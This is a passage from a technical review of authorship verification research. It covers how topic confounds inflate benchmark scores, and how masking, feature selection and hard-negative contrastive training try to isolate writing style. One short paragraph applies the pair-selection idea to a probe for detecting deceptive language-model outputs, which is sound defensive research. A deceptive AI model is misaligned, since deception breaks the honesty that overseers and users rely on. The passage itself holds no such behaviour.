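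They tested five verification methods. One compares counts of character n-grams. Another uses a compression program to measure how well one text helps to predict the other. Two more, LUAR and O2D2, are neural models. The fifth, TopicFit, deliberately ignores common words. For example, from "The dogs and cats are running in the garden," it keeps only *dogs*, *cats*, *running* and *garden*. The overall score in the table averages AUROC with three measures of the methods' yes-or-no decisions.

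| Method | AUROC, random fandoms | AUROC, HITS | Overall score, random fandoms | Overall score, HITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Compression | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| TopicFit | 0.961 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

TopicFit's scores fell significantly on the dissimilar fandoms, while those of character n-grams barely changed. Sawatphol and colleagues propose using this difference to test for reliance on topic. But the test is noisy. O2D2's overall score fell as much as TopicFit's, but its scores varied so much between test groups that the drop could be due to chance. O2D2's low scores probably reflect the small training sets.

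Leakage can also change which method looks best. Across five random collections, character n-grams had the better average rank in two, compression had the better rank in two, and they tied in one. With HITS, character n-grams led more clearly, with an average rank of 1.2 against 1.9 for compression.

Sawatphol and colleagues measured how well the rankings of methods from different test groups agreed, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.92 with HITS and 0.86 with random fandoms. This is a small improvement, since swapping two neighbors in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The rankings could also agree and still be wrong, if topic helped the same methods in every test group.

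### What do content words reveal?

TopicFit's AUROC of 0.95 on unseen and dissimilar fandoms is remarkable for a model that doesn't use function words. Leakage from the training data explains little of this result, because training supplies only the vocabulary and decision thresholds. TopicFit compares the word counts of two texts with a fixed formula and doesn't learn which authors write about which topics.

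The information must therefore be in the test pairs themselves. Two stories by the same author share more content words than two stories by different authors, for at least two possible reasons. Authors return to favorite subjects, such as school romances or battles. They also have favorite words, so one writer's characters *murmur* and *stroll* where another's *mutter* and *wander*, whatever the story is about.

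These preferences are part of style. Wang cites a study of eight novelists in which models using only content words and models using only function words did equally well. In another study, of Amazon reviews, a model given only content words scored slightly higher than one given none (0.795 against 0.786, where 1 is perfect). But reviewers also tend to buy the same kinds of products, so this result, too, could reflect either style or topic.

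TopicFit's score therefore shows that a program could do very well on the benchmark without using any of the features that researchers traditionally regard as style. It doesn't prove that such a program recognizes only topics, and making content words useless on a benchmark would probably remove some real evidence of authorship too.

A better way to measure how much topic matters in verification is to give the different-author pairs the same topic as the same-author pairs. *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) did this with journalists' articles and tweets, comparing a test on all topics with one on global politics alone, each using 75 journalists. The accuracy of an n-gram classifier fell from 70.4% to 64.5% on articles, and from 69.4% to 52.2%, close to guessing, on tweets. Even the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, a large language model prompted to look for stylistic clues, fell from 84.9%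 to 65.9% on tweets. Only one of the eight methods improved, and it was close to chance in both tests.

In attribution, by contrast, the same restriction raised the n-gram classifier's accuracy on articles from 45.6% to 65.8%, though methods based on a large language model lost about 10 to 12 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that a narrower vocabulary makes each author's distinctive phrases stand out. But global politics is a broad topic, so if one reporter covers China and another covers Israel, the classifier can still identify them by subject.

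### Tests across genres, years and languages

CROSSNEWS was mainly designed for comparisons across genres. Its test set has 100 articles and 100 tweets from each of 500 journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*. Because the same people wrote in both genres, a drop in accuracy can't come from a change of authors.

With 30 known articles from each journalist, the n-gram classifier named the right author of another article 61.4% of the time, but the right author of a tweet only 8.1% of the time. When it had known tweets and had to identify articles, it was right 3.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. The best method in these cross-genre tests compared vectors from a language model that Ma and colleagues had instructed to find stylistically similar text. It scored between 15% and 22%, depending on which genre the known texts came from and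 on the exact instruction.

The n-gram classifier's features help explain its failure. For verifying articles, the words it weighted most heavily were *said* and *trump*. For tweets, the most useful features included the hashtag and the @ sign. None of these is likely to distinguish a journalist in both genres.

Some of the remaining accuracy in the cross-genre test may still come from topic, since 97.6% of the journalists wrote mainly about one topic. A reporter who writes articles about sport probably tweets about it too.

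*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) introduced AVShift, a German benchmark with more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a fan-fiction website. Many of the writers in it had written stories, reviews of other people's stories, and posts in a discussion forum. Two reviews by the same writer are always about different stories, and two forum posts come from different discussions. As in the PAN data, writers can still return to similar subjects.

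The strongest system was Gemma 4, an open language model from Google with 31 billion parameters, which Kiefer and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. They measured correct decisions with F1, on which guessing would score about 0.5 here. On pairs of reviews, Gemma scored 0.89 after training on reviews, but about 0.2 less after training on stories or forum posts.

Training on a mixture of all the genres and genre pairs gave the best results on every comparison between genres, including 0.77 for reviews against forum posts. It beat training on only the pair of genres being tested. This is encouraging for varied training data, but the mixture included every combination in the test, so these results do not show how Gemma would handle a new genre.

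On CROSSNEWS, Kiefer and colleagues found that a model could transfer to a type of comparison missing from its training. Gemma scored 0.86 on pairs of an article and a tweet after training only on pairs of tweets, and 0.87 after training on article-tweet pairs. The best score Ma and colleagues had reported was 0.80. Poor transfer between genres is therefore not inevitable, although a journalist's regular subject could have helped here too.

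AVShift also measures the effect of time. The F1 was 0.90 for two reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for two written nine to ten years apart. For forum posts it fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68. Kiefer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that style changes over the years. Writers' topics probably change too, since a fan may have moved on to different stories after ten years.

They found no comparable effect of AI writing assistants. They divided the texts into four periods, the last running from 2023 to 2025, and tested on each period after training on the other three. The last period was not consistently harder, and for reviews it was the easiest. But nobody had recorded which texts were written with AI, so the last period may have contained few of them.

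The widest-ranging test so far is *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), which contains 428,150 texts by 153,825 authors in ten languages and 66 genres. Huang and colleagues evaluated 50 methods, 47 of them neural models, without training any on the benchmark. In the search task, a model receives one text and has to find another by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best model ranked a matching text in its top five only 25.8% of the time.

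This is not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.99 at PAN, because searching is much harder than comparing two texts. The best AUROC in AuthBench's own verification task was 0.968, which means a pair of texts by different authors outscores a pair by the same author 3.2% of the time. If the same rate held in a typical search, about 700 texts by other authors would rank above the right one.

Even the 0.968 may depend heavily on a confound, the language of the texts. Huang and colleagues calculated it over all pairs in a pool of texts in ten languages. Judging by each language's share of the texts, about 87% of random pairs would be in two different languages. If each author writes in only one language, a rule that checked only whether the languages matched would have an AUROC of about 0.93. This confound might also explain why the search task's best model, which was built to work across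 languages, reached only 0.920 in verification.

In the search task, the best model for each genre succeeded 83.8% of the time on research papers but only 8.8% of the time on reviews of film and other media. Length matters, since the longest texts were much easier than the shortest, but subject matter may matter too. Researchers often write several papers on one problem, while film reviewers discuss a different film each time. The search task accepts any other text by the same author, including one on the same topic, so a model can succeed on research papers by finding another paper about the same problem.

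## Does hiding topic words leave the author's style intact?

Testing on new topics can show that a classifier relies on subject matter, but it doesn't fix the classifier. The simplest fix is masking, which hides topic words before the text goes into the classifier. Masking works with almost any classifier, but someone has to decide in advance which words belong to the topic and which to the author.

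Text distortion, which Stamatatos introduced in 2017, keeps the *k* most frequent words of English and replaces every other word with asterisks. One version uses a single asterisk per word, and the other uses one per letter, which preserves the length of the hidden word. Numbers are replaced with number signs, one per number in the first version and one per digit in the second. Punctuation stays in place.

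Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, use grammar to decide which words to hide. Their program first labels each word with its part of speech. It then keeps anything on a list of about 1,000 function words, auxiliary verbs, general adverbs and stock phrases, and replaces most of the remaining words with symbols: # for a noun, § for a name, Ø for a verb, @ for an adjective, © for an adverb and μ for a number in digits. It also keeps punctuation, spelled-out numbers and interjections such as *hmm*, because they may reflect personal habits.

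Here is one of Halvani and Graner's example sentences in each version, with *k* set to 170 for text distortion:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | `As an example, let us analyze the following English sentence.` |
| Text distortion, one asterisk per word | `As an *, * us * the * * *.` |
| Text distortion, one asterisk per letter | `As an *******, *** us ******* the ********* ******* ********.` |
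| POSNoise | `As an example, let us Ø the following @ #.` |

POSNoise keeps *example* because it belongs to a stock phrase. All three masked versions hide that the sentence is about language. They also hide *analyze*, which this writer chose over *examine* or *look at*, so masking removes some evidence of style along with the topic.

### How much does masking help?

Wang reports Stamatatos's results for the *Guardian* columnists. Text distortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the test articles were on a new topic, and from 39.4% to 58.9% when they were in a new genre. In both cases, subject matter was likely to mislead the classifier. It was unlikely to do so for ten Reuters journalists who all wrote corporate news, and there text distortion lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.6% to 78.2%.

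The results depend on *k*. A small *k* hides many words that reflect style, while a large one leaves topic words such as *system* and *data* visible. Halvani and Graner chose 170 because style words on the frequency list outnumber topic words by the widest margin at that cutoff.

They then compared the two kinds of masking using six verification methods on seven collections of English texts, including novels, chat logs and scientific papers. POSNoise gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 42 comparisons. The largest gain was on scientific papers, where the accuracy of a method based on text compression rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The average gain for each method was between 1.8 and 4.9 percentage points.

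This comparison gave POSNoise an advantage, because its list is about six times as long as text distortion's list of 170 words. Halvani and Graner also ran text distortion with 1,000 words, and by their figures POSNoise won 23 of those comparisons, lost 17 and tied two. But the extra words also made it easier for a separate classifier to recognize the texts' topics, so some of text distortion's improvement may have come from topic.

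Masking topic words with POSNoise lowered accuracy in 24 of the 42 comparisons, raised it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. It lowered accuracy in 21 of the 28 comparisons for the four methods that use character sequences, but raised it in 11 of the 14 for the two methods that count frequent words. Masking may help a word-counting method by giving it something new to count, such as how often the writer uses nouns.

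Masking can lower accuracy without removing style, because the unmasked score may have depended on topic. In two of the collections, one from Reddit and one from another discussion site, the compared texts always came from different forums, and masking changed the average accuracy of the four character-based methods by less than a point. The same methods lost an average of 5.7 points on *Telegraph* articles and 4.7 on Wikipedia discussions, where the compared texts could share a topic. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from topic, although masking also removed a journalist's favorite nouns and verbs, which are part of style.

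### Ignoring features instead of hiding words

Feature selection is a milder approach. It leaves the text as it is but ignores some of the features that a classifier could count.

Character n-grams are good candidates because they mix several kinds of information. In *Not All Character N-grams Are Created Equal*, Sapkota, Bethard and colleagues (2015) sorted three-character sequences into ten types according to where they occur. In their example sentence, *act* appears at the start of *actors* and at the end of *pact*. An ordinary count combines the two, but Sapkota and colleagues counted them separately.

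They trained a classifier on each type alone. One test used 50 Reuters journalists, all writing corporate news. The other used the 13 *Guardian* columnists, with training on one topic and testing on another. In the examples below, an underscore stands for a space.

| Type | Example | Accuracy, same topic (50 authors) | Accuracy, new topic (13 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | *act* in *actors* | 61.9% | 41.6% |
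| End of a word | *ors* in *actors* | 59.6% | 36.7% |
| Space, then start of a word | *_ac* | 57.0% | 41.9% |
| End of a word, then space | *rs_* | 51.0% | 38.1% |
| Whole word | *see* | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| Middle of a word | *cto* in *actors* | 61.0% | 37.8% |
| Across two words | *s_w* | 51.2% | 32.2% |
| Punctuation first | *-fa* | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Punctuation in the middle | *d-f* | 12.4% | 46.1% |
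| Punctuation last | *ne.* | 36.5% | 37.3% |

The two columns have different numbers of authors, so the rankings are more informative than the percentages. Runs with punctuation in the middle ranked last when the topic stayed the same and first when it changed. Runs from the middle of a word, which often reveal the word's meaning, dropped from second to seventh. Sapkota and colleagues concluded that affixes (the beginnings and endings of words) and punctuation account for almost all the value of character n-grams. But on a new topic, word endings did no better than whole words.

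Removing quotations from the Reuters articles may exaggerate the contrast. Sapkota and colleagues did this because quoted speech isn't the journalist's own writing, but it would also have removed many quotation marks and the commas around them, leaving less punctuation from which to identify the journalist.

Combining the useful types worked better than using any one of them. Wang reports that a classifier using affix and punctuation runs together scored 57.0% on new topics, with about a third fewer features than one using all character runs, which scored 55.6%. The improvement is small, but the classifier did no worse without the runs most closely tied to content.

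In a study that Wang describes, Markov and colleagues (2018) started with a Naive Bayes classifier that used runs of characters from affixes and punctuation. It was 58.4% accurate on new topics in the *Guardian* collection. Replacing digits and names with symbols and separating punctuation marks raised this to 64.3%. They then raised the minimum number of times a run had to occur in the training texts from five to 200. This left only 341 features, about 12% of the previous number, but accuracy rose to 73.2%.

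Rarer runs are more likely to come from a few articles on one subject, so they can mislead a classifier as the word *marijuana* did in the student texts. A run that occurs hundreds of times, such as *ing*, is much less likely to depend on a single subject.

The best cutoff varies, though. Wang describes an earlier experiment by Grieve with forty columnists, in which the best word list contained words that appeared in at least ten of an author's texts. A lower cutoff let in content words and reduced accuracy, while a higher one left too few words to tell the columnists apart. In Stamatatos's work on the *Guardian* articles, the best number of character runs changed with the topic and genre. A researcher therefore needs to choose the cutoff on a third topic, because choosing it on the test topic would overstate the result.

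### Which words are worth hiding?

Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), whose results Wang also reports, provide the most direct evidence on this question. They masked proper nouns, such as *London*, separately from common nouns, such as *city*. Their classifier built a model of each author that predicted the next character from the preceding ones. It then chose the author whose model best predicted the disputed text.

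In the *Guardian* collection, masking proper nouns raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3% on new topics and from 69.8% to 82.6% in a new genre. Masking common nouns had almost no effect on new topics, lowering accuracy to 69.1%. But on a collection of only film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%.

Names probably do so much damage because they are long, distinctive and often repeated. Once a model has been trained on one columnist's articles that name a politician, it can predict most of the name's letters from the first few. Any article that mentions the politician is then attributed to that columnist.

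The loss on film reviews is as ambiguous as TopicFit's high score, since common nouns may reveal a reviewer's favorite kinds of film or favorite words, such as *flick* or *movie*. Hiding the nouns barely mattered in the *Guardian* test, possibly because writers' favorite words had helped the classifier about as much as the change of topic had misled it.

Neural networks also rely on names. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* used methods for explaining a model's decisions to examine BERT-based verification models trained on the PAN fan fiction. The models gave too much weight to named entities, such as the names of people and places, which in fan fiction often reveal the fandom. Models trained on texts without named entities did better, including on DarkReddit, a separate collection of forum posts.

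Wang concludes that proper nouns are the safest words to remove, and that researchers should test any other class of words on their own texts before hiding it. Names can also be evidence of style, since one writer may say *the Prime Minister* where another uses the surname. But writers are much less free to choose which names appear in a text about a given event.

### A classifier built for masked text

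Methods designed for ordinary text may make poor use of masked text. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024; current version April 2026) introduces LambdaG, a verification method designed to work with the text that remains after masking. It is based on the theory that people store frequent sequences of words as habits, and that these sequences differ from person to person.

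LambdaG first applies POSNoise to every text. In a restaurant review, "started with a basket of freshly baked bread" might become `started with a # of © Ø #`. LambdaG then builds a grammar model from the known author's masked texts. This model estimates how likely each word or symbol is, given up to nine preceding ones in the same sentence. LambdaG also builds 100 reference models from other people's sentences, each using the same number of sentences as the author's model.

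For each word or symbol *t* in the disputed text, LambdaG calculates

λ(*t*) = average of ln[*P*(*t* | preceding words, author) / *P*(*t* | preceding words, reference)],

where the average covers the 100 reference models. Suppose the author's model gives *of* a probability of 0.6 after `started with a #`, and every reference model gives it 0.3. The word then adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the score. If the next symbol has a probability of 0.1 for the author and 0.4 for the others, it subtracts ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A high total is evidence that the known author wrote the text. A further step uses pairs with known answers to convert the total into a measure of the strength of the evidence.

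Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on twelve collections, and it ranked first on seven of them and second on four. They also ran LambdaG without the mask and found that masking raised its accuracy on all twelve, by 0.5 to 8 points.

It is doubtful that the gains came from removing misleading topics, because the smallest gain was in the collection where this should have helped most. That collection contains posts from two Stack Exchange communities, one about statistics and one about academic life. Texts by the same author always came from different communities, while texts by different authors came from the same one, so topic pointed to the wrong answer. Yet hiding topic words led to only about one more correct decision in 228.

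A likelier explanation is that masking gives the grammar model more examples of each pattern. Long sequences of actual words rarely recur in a text of a few hundred words. Once the nouns are hidden, *a basket of bread* and *a plate of pasta* become the same sequence, so the model can learn the pattern from both.

Nini and colleagues also replaced POSNoise's symbols with plain asterisks, keeping the same words readable. Accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction, and not at all on the Stack Exchange posts. At least for this method, which words stay readable matters much more than what replaces the others. POSNoise's lead over text distortion may therefore come more from its longer list of readable words than from its part-of-speech symbols.

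The method is still in use. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) includes the same grammar model, with POSNoise as its first step.

Masking worked less well for LUAR, a neural model that turns texts into vectors. Nini and colleagues trained it further on each collection, once with masked texts and once with the originals. The masked version was less accurate on ten of the twelve collections, and on Reuters news masking lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 58.3%. But on the Stack Exchange posts, where topic was misleading, masking raised accuracy from 61.4% to 68.0%, so LUAR had clearly been using topic there. The losses elsewhere are harder to interpret, because LUAR had learned from ordinary text before this experiment and may have handled the masking symbols poorly.

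Wang finds a similar pattern across other studies. Masking tends to help word- and character-counting methods when the topic changes, but fixed masks tend to hurt neural models that learn author vectors. In one such study, a search for texts by the same author found 22.6% of them without a mask, 19.1% with part-of-speech masking, and 24.7% with a mask that the model learned. No study that Wang reviewed applied the same masks to both kinds of model, so the cause of the difference is still unclear.

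### What does a mask miss?

Masked text still contains information about topic, because function words do. Mikros and Argiri found that some of the most common words in Greek vary with the subject. Halvani and Graner later measured the effect in English by training a classifier to recognize topics from function words alone. It was right 56% of the time on a news collection with four topics (guessing would be right about 25% of the time), 70% on BBC news with five (about 20%), and 35% on questions from Yahoo with ten (about 10%).

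Text masked with POSNoise gave similar results. Topic recognition was up to about 35 points better on unmasked text, so the mask removed a lot of topic information but far from all of it. Hiding the function words too would remove more topic information, but Mosteller and Wallace used those words to identify Madison.

Masking topic words also leaves much of the genre visible. In one of Nini and colleagues' examples, an Amazon review of a mascara becomes `I got a @ # that was @ to # #`. The product is gone, but the sentence still looks like a customer's account of a purchase. Genre also affected LambdaG's accuracy on masked text, which fell by 27 points on chat logs when the reference models came from academic papers instead of chat logs.

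The features that a mask preserves can also contain confounds. Both text distortion and POSNoise keep punctuation, and Sapkota and colleagues found that it carried over well to new topics. But Wang points out that a punctuation-only study of 651 authors could not separate the authors' habits from those of their editors. If one editor handled all of a columnist's articles, a classifier could learn the editor's use of commas, just as it could learn the patterns of a language model that had polished the text. Testing on a new topic wouldn't expose this mistake, because the same editor would probably have handled those articles too.

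## Can a model be trained to ignore topic?

A researcher can choose training examples so that topic doesn't help identify the author, instead of masking topic words. This approach suits neural models that learn author vectors.

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, describe how they trained one such model, LUAR. It turns short excerpts from up to 16 texts by one person into a single vector of 512 numbers. Each training batch contains 256 collections of texts, two from each of 128 authors. For each collection *i*, training reduces

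loss(*i*) = −ln [exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)/τ)],

where *j* is the other collection by the same author, *k* runs over every collection in the batch except *i*, *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and τ is a constant, set to 0.01. Reducing this loss pulls same-author vectors together and pushes the others apart, which is called contrastive training.

Suppose an author's two collections have a similarity of 0.80, and a batch contains only one other collection. If its similarity to *i* is 0.78, the fraction is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If its similarity is 0.70, the loss is only about 0.00005. Another author's texts therefore affect training only when their vector is close to *i*'s. Two people picked at random from a large website usually write about different things, so vectors that record subject matter will keep most of them apart. The loss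 is then so low that training does little to teach the model style.

### Comparing people in the same conversation

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much the choice of pairs matters. Using posts from 100 Reddit forums, they matched each of 210,000 training posts with another post by the same author and one by a different author. They built the training set three times, changing only where the different author's post came from: anywhere in the data, the same forum, or the same conversation. A different author's post chosen because its topic resembles the original's is called a hard negative.

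They trained the language model RoBERTa on each set and tested it on all three kinds of pairs, using new authors. The table gives the AUROC.

| Different-author pairs in training | Test pairs from anywhere | Test pairs from the same forum | Test pairs from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no authorship training) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| From the same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
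| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Topic alone could explain most of the 0.79. In that test, 55% of same-author pairs came from the same forum, but only 2% of different-author pairs did. A rule that checked only whether two posts came from the same forum would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.02)/2 ≈ 0.77. The model didn't see the forum's name, but a post's subject often indicates which forum it came from.

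In the same-conversation test, every different-author pair comes from a single conversation, but only 27% of same-author pairs do, so a model that treats similar topics as a sign of one author will tend to be wrong. The model trained on unrestricted pairs still scored 0.58, slightly above the 0.53 of untrained RoBERTa, so it had probably learned some style too.

This imbalance could also teach a model the opposite shortcut, that posts from the same conversation have different authors. A rule based on that alone would score about 0.87 on the same-conversation test but only 0.37 on pairs from anywhere. The model trained on same-conversation pairs scored nearly the same on both tests, 0.69 and 0.71, so it can't have relied much on this shortcut. But training this way lowered its score by eight points on the test where topic was useful.

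To find out what this model had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted 14,756 posts into seven groups by their vectors. In one group, 97% of the posts had no final punctuation, compared with an average of 37% in the others. In another, 90% used a type of apostrophe that was almost absent elsewhere. These features have little to do with topic, but the type of apostrophe may depend on the writer's phone or keyboard, so controlling for topic doesn't guarantee that the remaining cues are style.

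### Does style outweigh content?

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a test, STEL-or-Content, of whether a model gives more weight to style than to content. Take the sentence *r u coming 2 the party?* One alternative, *Are you coming to the party?*, has the same content in a different style. Another, *idk what hes on about*, has a similar style but different content. The model passes if its vector for the original sentence is closer to its vector for the second alternative than to its vector for the first. A model that guessed at random would pass half the time.

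Without contrastive training, RoBERTa put style ahead of content 5% of the time. Contrastive training raised this to 24% when the different-author posts came from anywhere, 32% when they came from the same forum, and 42% when they came from the same conversation. Training on different-author posts that were more likely to share a topic clearly helped, but content still outweighed style more than half the time.

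The 42% is an average of very different results. The model passed 69% of the items on formality, 24% on simple versus complex wording, 4% on contractions and 3% on replacing letters with digits. Contractions are an especially harsh test. *I don't know him* and *I do not know him* are almost the same sentence, and the model has to place one of them closer to an unrelated sentence because of a single contraction. A model could be good at recognizing authors without passing this test.

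A model could also pass without capturing much about style, by pushing apart texts with the same content. Wegmann and colleagues therefore advise using the test alongside others, including the original STEL, in which content can't help. On the original STEL, the model trained on same-conversation pairs scored 71%, below untrained RoBERTa's 80%. Training had apparently made it somewhat less sensitive to complex wording and to digits used as letters, although many of the test items on complexity were ambiguous.

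### More variety or better pairs?

Training on several topics per author also weakens the link between author and topic. Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, tried this on the 21 students' texts that Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues collected. Within each genre, they trained classifiers on one topic or on five, then tested them on a topic they had not been trained on. On chat, the accuracy of character n-grams rose from 27.6% with one training topic to 57.5% with five.

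Training on five topics also meant training on five times as much text, so Sapkota and colleagues ran another comparison with four short training texts per author, either all on one topic or each on a different one. Accuracy was higher with the varied texts in all 24 combinations of genre and feature type, but the gain was less than three percentage points in 22 of them. The largest gain was on phone interviews, where accuracy with character n-grams rose from 18.8% to 26.4%.

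Even these gains may not come from the variety of topics. Each student wrote only one text per topic in each genre, and Sapkota and colleagues cut each text into five pieces. The four training texts on a single topic were therefore pieces of one original, while those on four topics came from four originals. Samples written on four separate occasions might help even if the topic never changed.

To study variety across whole websites, Rivera Soto and colleagues trained LUAR on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews or fan fiction, then measured how often it ranked the right author among the top eight candidates. The Reddit model succeeded 68.9% of the time on Amazon and 41.6% of the time on fan fiction. Both scores were over 80% of those achieved by models trained on those sites. The Amazon model scored only 23.7% on Reddit, compared with 65.6% for the Reddit model.

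They attribute Reddit's advantage to its size and wide range of topics. Size clearly mattered, because when they cut the Reddit data from a million authors to 100,000, the number in the Amazon data, the two models did about equally well on fan fiction (36.7% and 36.4%). But adding as many as 400,000 more Amazon authors, who had each written fewer reviews, barely helped. More authors may help mainly when they write about a variety of topics.

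Adding a second website to the training data could even make a model perform worse. A model trained on both Reddit and fan fiction scored 53.5% on Amazon, 15 points lower than one trained on Reddit alone. One possible reason is that no training author appeared on both sites, so the model could tell many pairs of authors apart by recognizing which site each text came from.

Fincke and Boschee (2024) provide evidence for this explanation in *Separating Style from Substance*. Their training data came from eight sources, including Reddit, news and medical articles, and each author again appeared in only one. They tested their system on people who had written in more than one of five genres, such as board-game reviews and instructions. Given texts by one person, the system had to rank another text by that person among the top eight in a collection with over 21,000 authors.

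They changed the training pairs in two ways. They paired the two texts by each author that were least similar in meaning (a hard positive), leaving out authors whose texts were too similar to one another. They also filled each batch with authors who had written similar texts, which provided hard negatives. They found these authors using the model's own vectors and updated the batches after every pass through the data. The table gives the success rate for each combination.

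| Same-author pairs | Authors in a batch | Search within one genre | Search across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Random | Similar | 71.3% | 31.1% |
| Dissimilar | Random | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Dissimilar | Similar | 66.4% | 36.7% |

Using both changes raised cross-genre success by 62.7% in relative terms, even though the training data had no examples of one person writing in two genres. Hard negatives helped both within and across genres. Hard positives helped across genres but lowered success within a genre, where similar subject matter is a useful clue. Part of that loss may have come from excluding half of the authors. Across genres, careful selection mattered more than the number of authors. A stricter limit on similarity left only 129,725 of the 413,169 authors but gave the best cross-genre result, 37.5%.

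Hard negatives also determined whether variety helped. Going from Reddit alone to all eight sources reduced cross-genre success from 31.9% to 28.9% with random batches, but increased it from 34.1% to 36.7% when each batch contained similar authors. A varied collection can therefore add a new confound if each author appears in only one part of it. Variety within each author's texts seems to help when combined with similarity between different authors' texts.

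Fincke and Boschee also tried replacing content words with their parts of speech, which reduced cross-genre success from 22.5% to 19.9%. Wang reports that a later system from the same group beat earlier ones by 22 and 34 points on two collections of this kind. The later system added a second model to reorder the search results, trained on pairs chosen to avoid topical cues. Since the whole system changed, the choice of pairs may account for only part of the gain.

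Researchers can choose pairs for a deception probe in the same way. Bajwa and Poesio's examples are already hard negatives with respect to content, because the same fact appears under both an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Hard positives would be deceptive examples that share as little as possible besides the deception.

### Varying one style feature at a time

Real authors differ in many ways at once, and even people in the same conversation don't say the same things. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *StyleDistance* by having GPT-4 write the training examples. They chose 40 features of style, such as active voice, contractions, long words and emoji. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, where one sentence had the feature and the other had less of it or none. Students who checked a sample agreed with the labels 92%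 of the time.

Patel and colleagues then arranged the sentences in sets of three. A set for active voice might contain an active sentence about a handbag, an active sentence about tropical diseases and a passive version of the handbag sentence. Training moves the two active sentences closer together and pushes the passive one away, although it is about the same handbag. In half of the sets, the sentence pushed away had different content from the first sentence, so that the model would also learn to compare unrelated texts.

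A model trained only on these sentences averaged 31% on STEL-or-Content, and one trained on an equal mix of these and the Reddit data from Wegmann and colleagues averaged 29%. The model trained on same-conversation pairs averaged 22%, and LUAR averaged 3%. The 22% is lower than the 42% reported earlier for the same kind of model because Patel and colleagues added emoji and weighted all features equally, whereas the original average gave formality much more weight than contractions.

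They also tested whether the model could handle features it hadn't been trained on. They first left the tested features out of training, then also left out any related ones. The table gives the STEL-or-Content scores, with those of untrained RoBERTa for comparison.

| Feature tested | Untrained RoBERTa | Trained on all 40 features | Tested features left out | Related features also left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
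| Formality | 9% | 73% | 67% | 49% |
| Simple or complex wording | 1% | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| Digits used as letters | 13% | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Contractions | 0% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Emoji | 3% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |

Patel and colleagues describe this as retaining 65% and then 50% of the model's performance. Those figures match the share the model keeps of its gain over untrained RoBERTa, since (22 − 5)/(31 − 5) ≈ 65% and (18 − 5)/(31 − 5) = 50%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the method generalizes reasonably well to new features.

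The results are less encouraging when broken down by feature, because formality and complexity account for all of the retained gain. When the tested feature and related ones were left out of training, scores for digits, contractions and emoji fell back to about the level of untrained RoBERTa. Formality and complexity show up in many smaller habits, such as long words and elaborate sentences, and some of those were still in the training data, whereas using contractions is a single habit. Training on many styles therefore seems to help with a new style when it is made up of familiar parts, but not when it depends on a feature the model was never trained to distinguish.

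### What does a model lose by ignoring topic?

*STEB* compares these models on a much larger set of tests. It scores how well a model finds authors as 100 times the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first correct text in the search results. A model that always put a correct text first would score 100, and one that always put it second would score 50. Content independence is the share of items a model passes on tests similar to STEL-or-Content. The last two columns give the AUROC for verifying authorship when topic is a useful clue and when it isn't.

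| Model | Finding authors | Content independence | Verification, topic useful | Verification, topic not useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.6 | 0.106 | 0.866 | 0.612 |
| Trained on same-conversation pairs | 45.9 | 0.323 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 0.442 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, no authorship training | 63.2 | 0.187 | 0.777 | 0.559 |

No model did well at both finding authors and ignoring content. LUAR was easily the best at finding authors, but it scored almost the same on content independence as a basic RoBERTa with no authorship training (0.103). The model trained on same-conversation pairs scored about four points higher than LUAR on verification when topic was no help, and about seven points lower when topic did help.

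The 32-point gap in finding authors is too large to attribute entirely to ignoring topic. LUAR is designed to combine many texts by one person, while the other model learned from single posts. DeBERTa, a general language model, also beat the conversation-trained model in the search without having learned anything about authors. StyleDistance's training included data from two of the eleven content-independence tests, and without those two it led the conversation-trained model by only about two points.

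LUAR's vectors could contain a lot of information about style despite its low content independence, because the test measures only whether style or content has the stronger influence. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) trained models of LUAR's type on text with the nouns masked, and then with main verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked too. The heavier mask hid nearly half of all the words and punctuation marks, but the models' ability to find authors in ordinary text usually fell only a little, and in some cases it improved.

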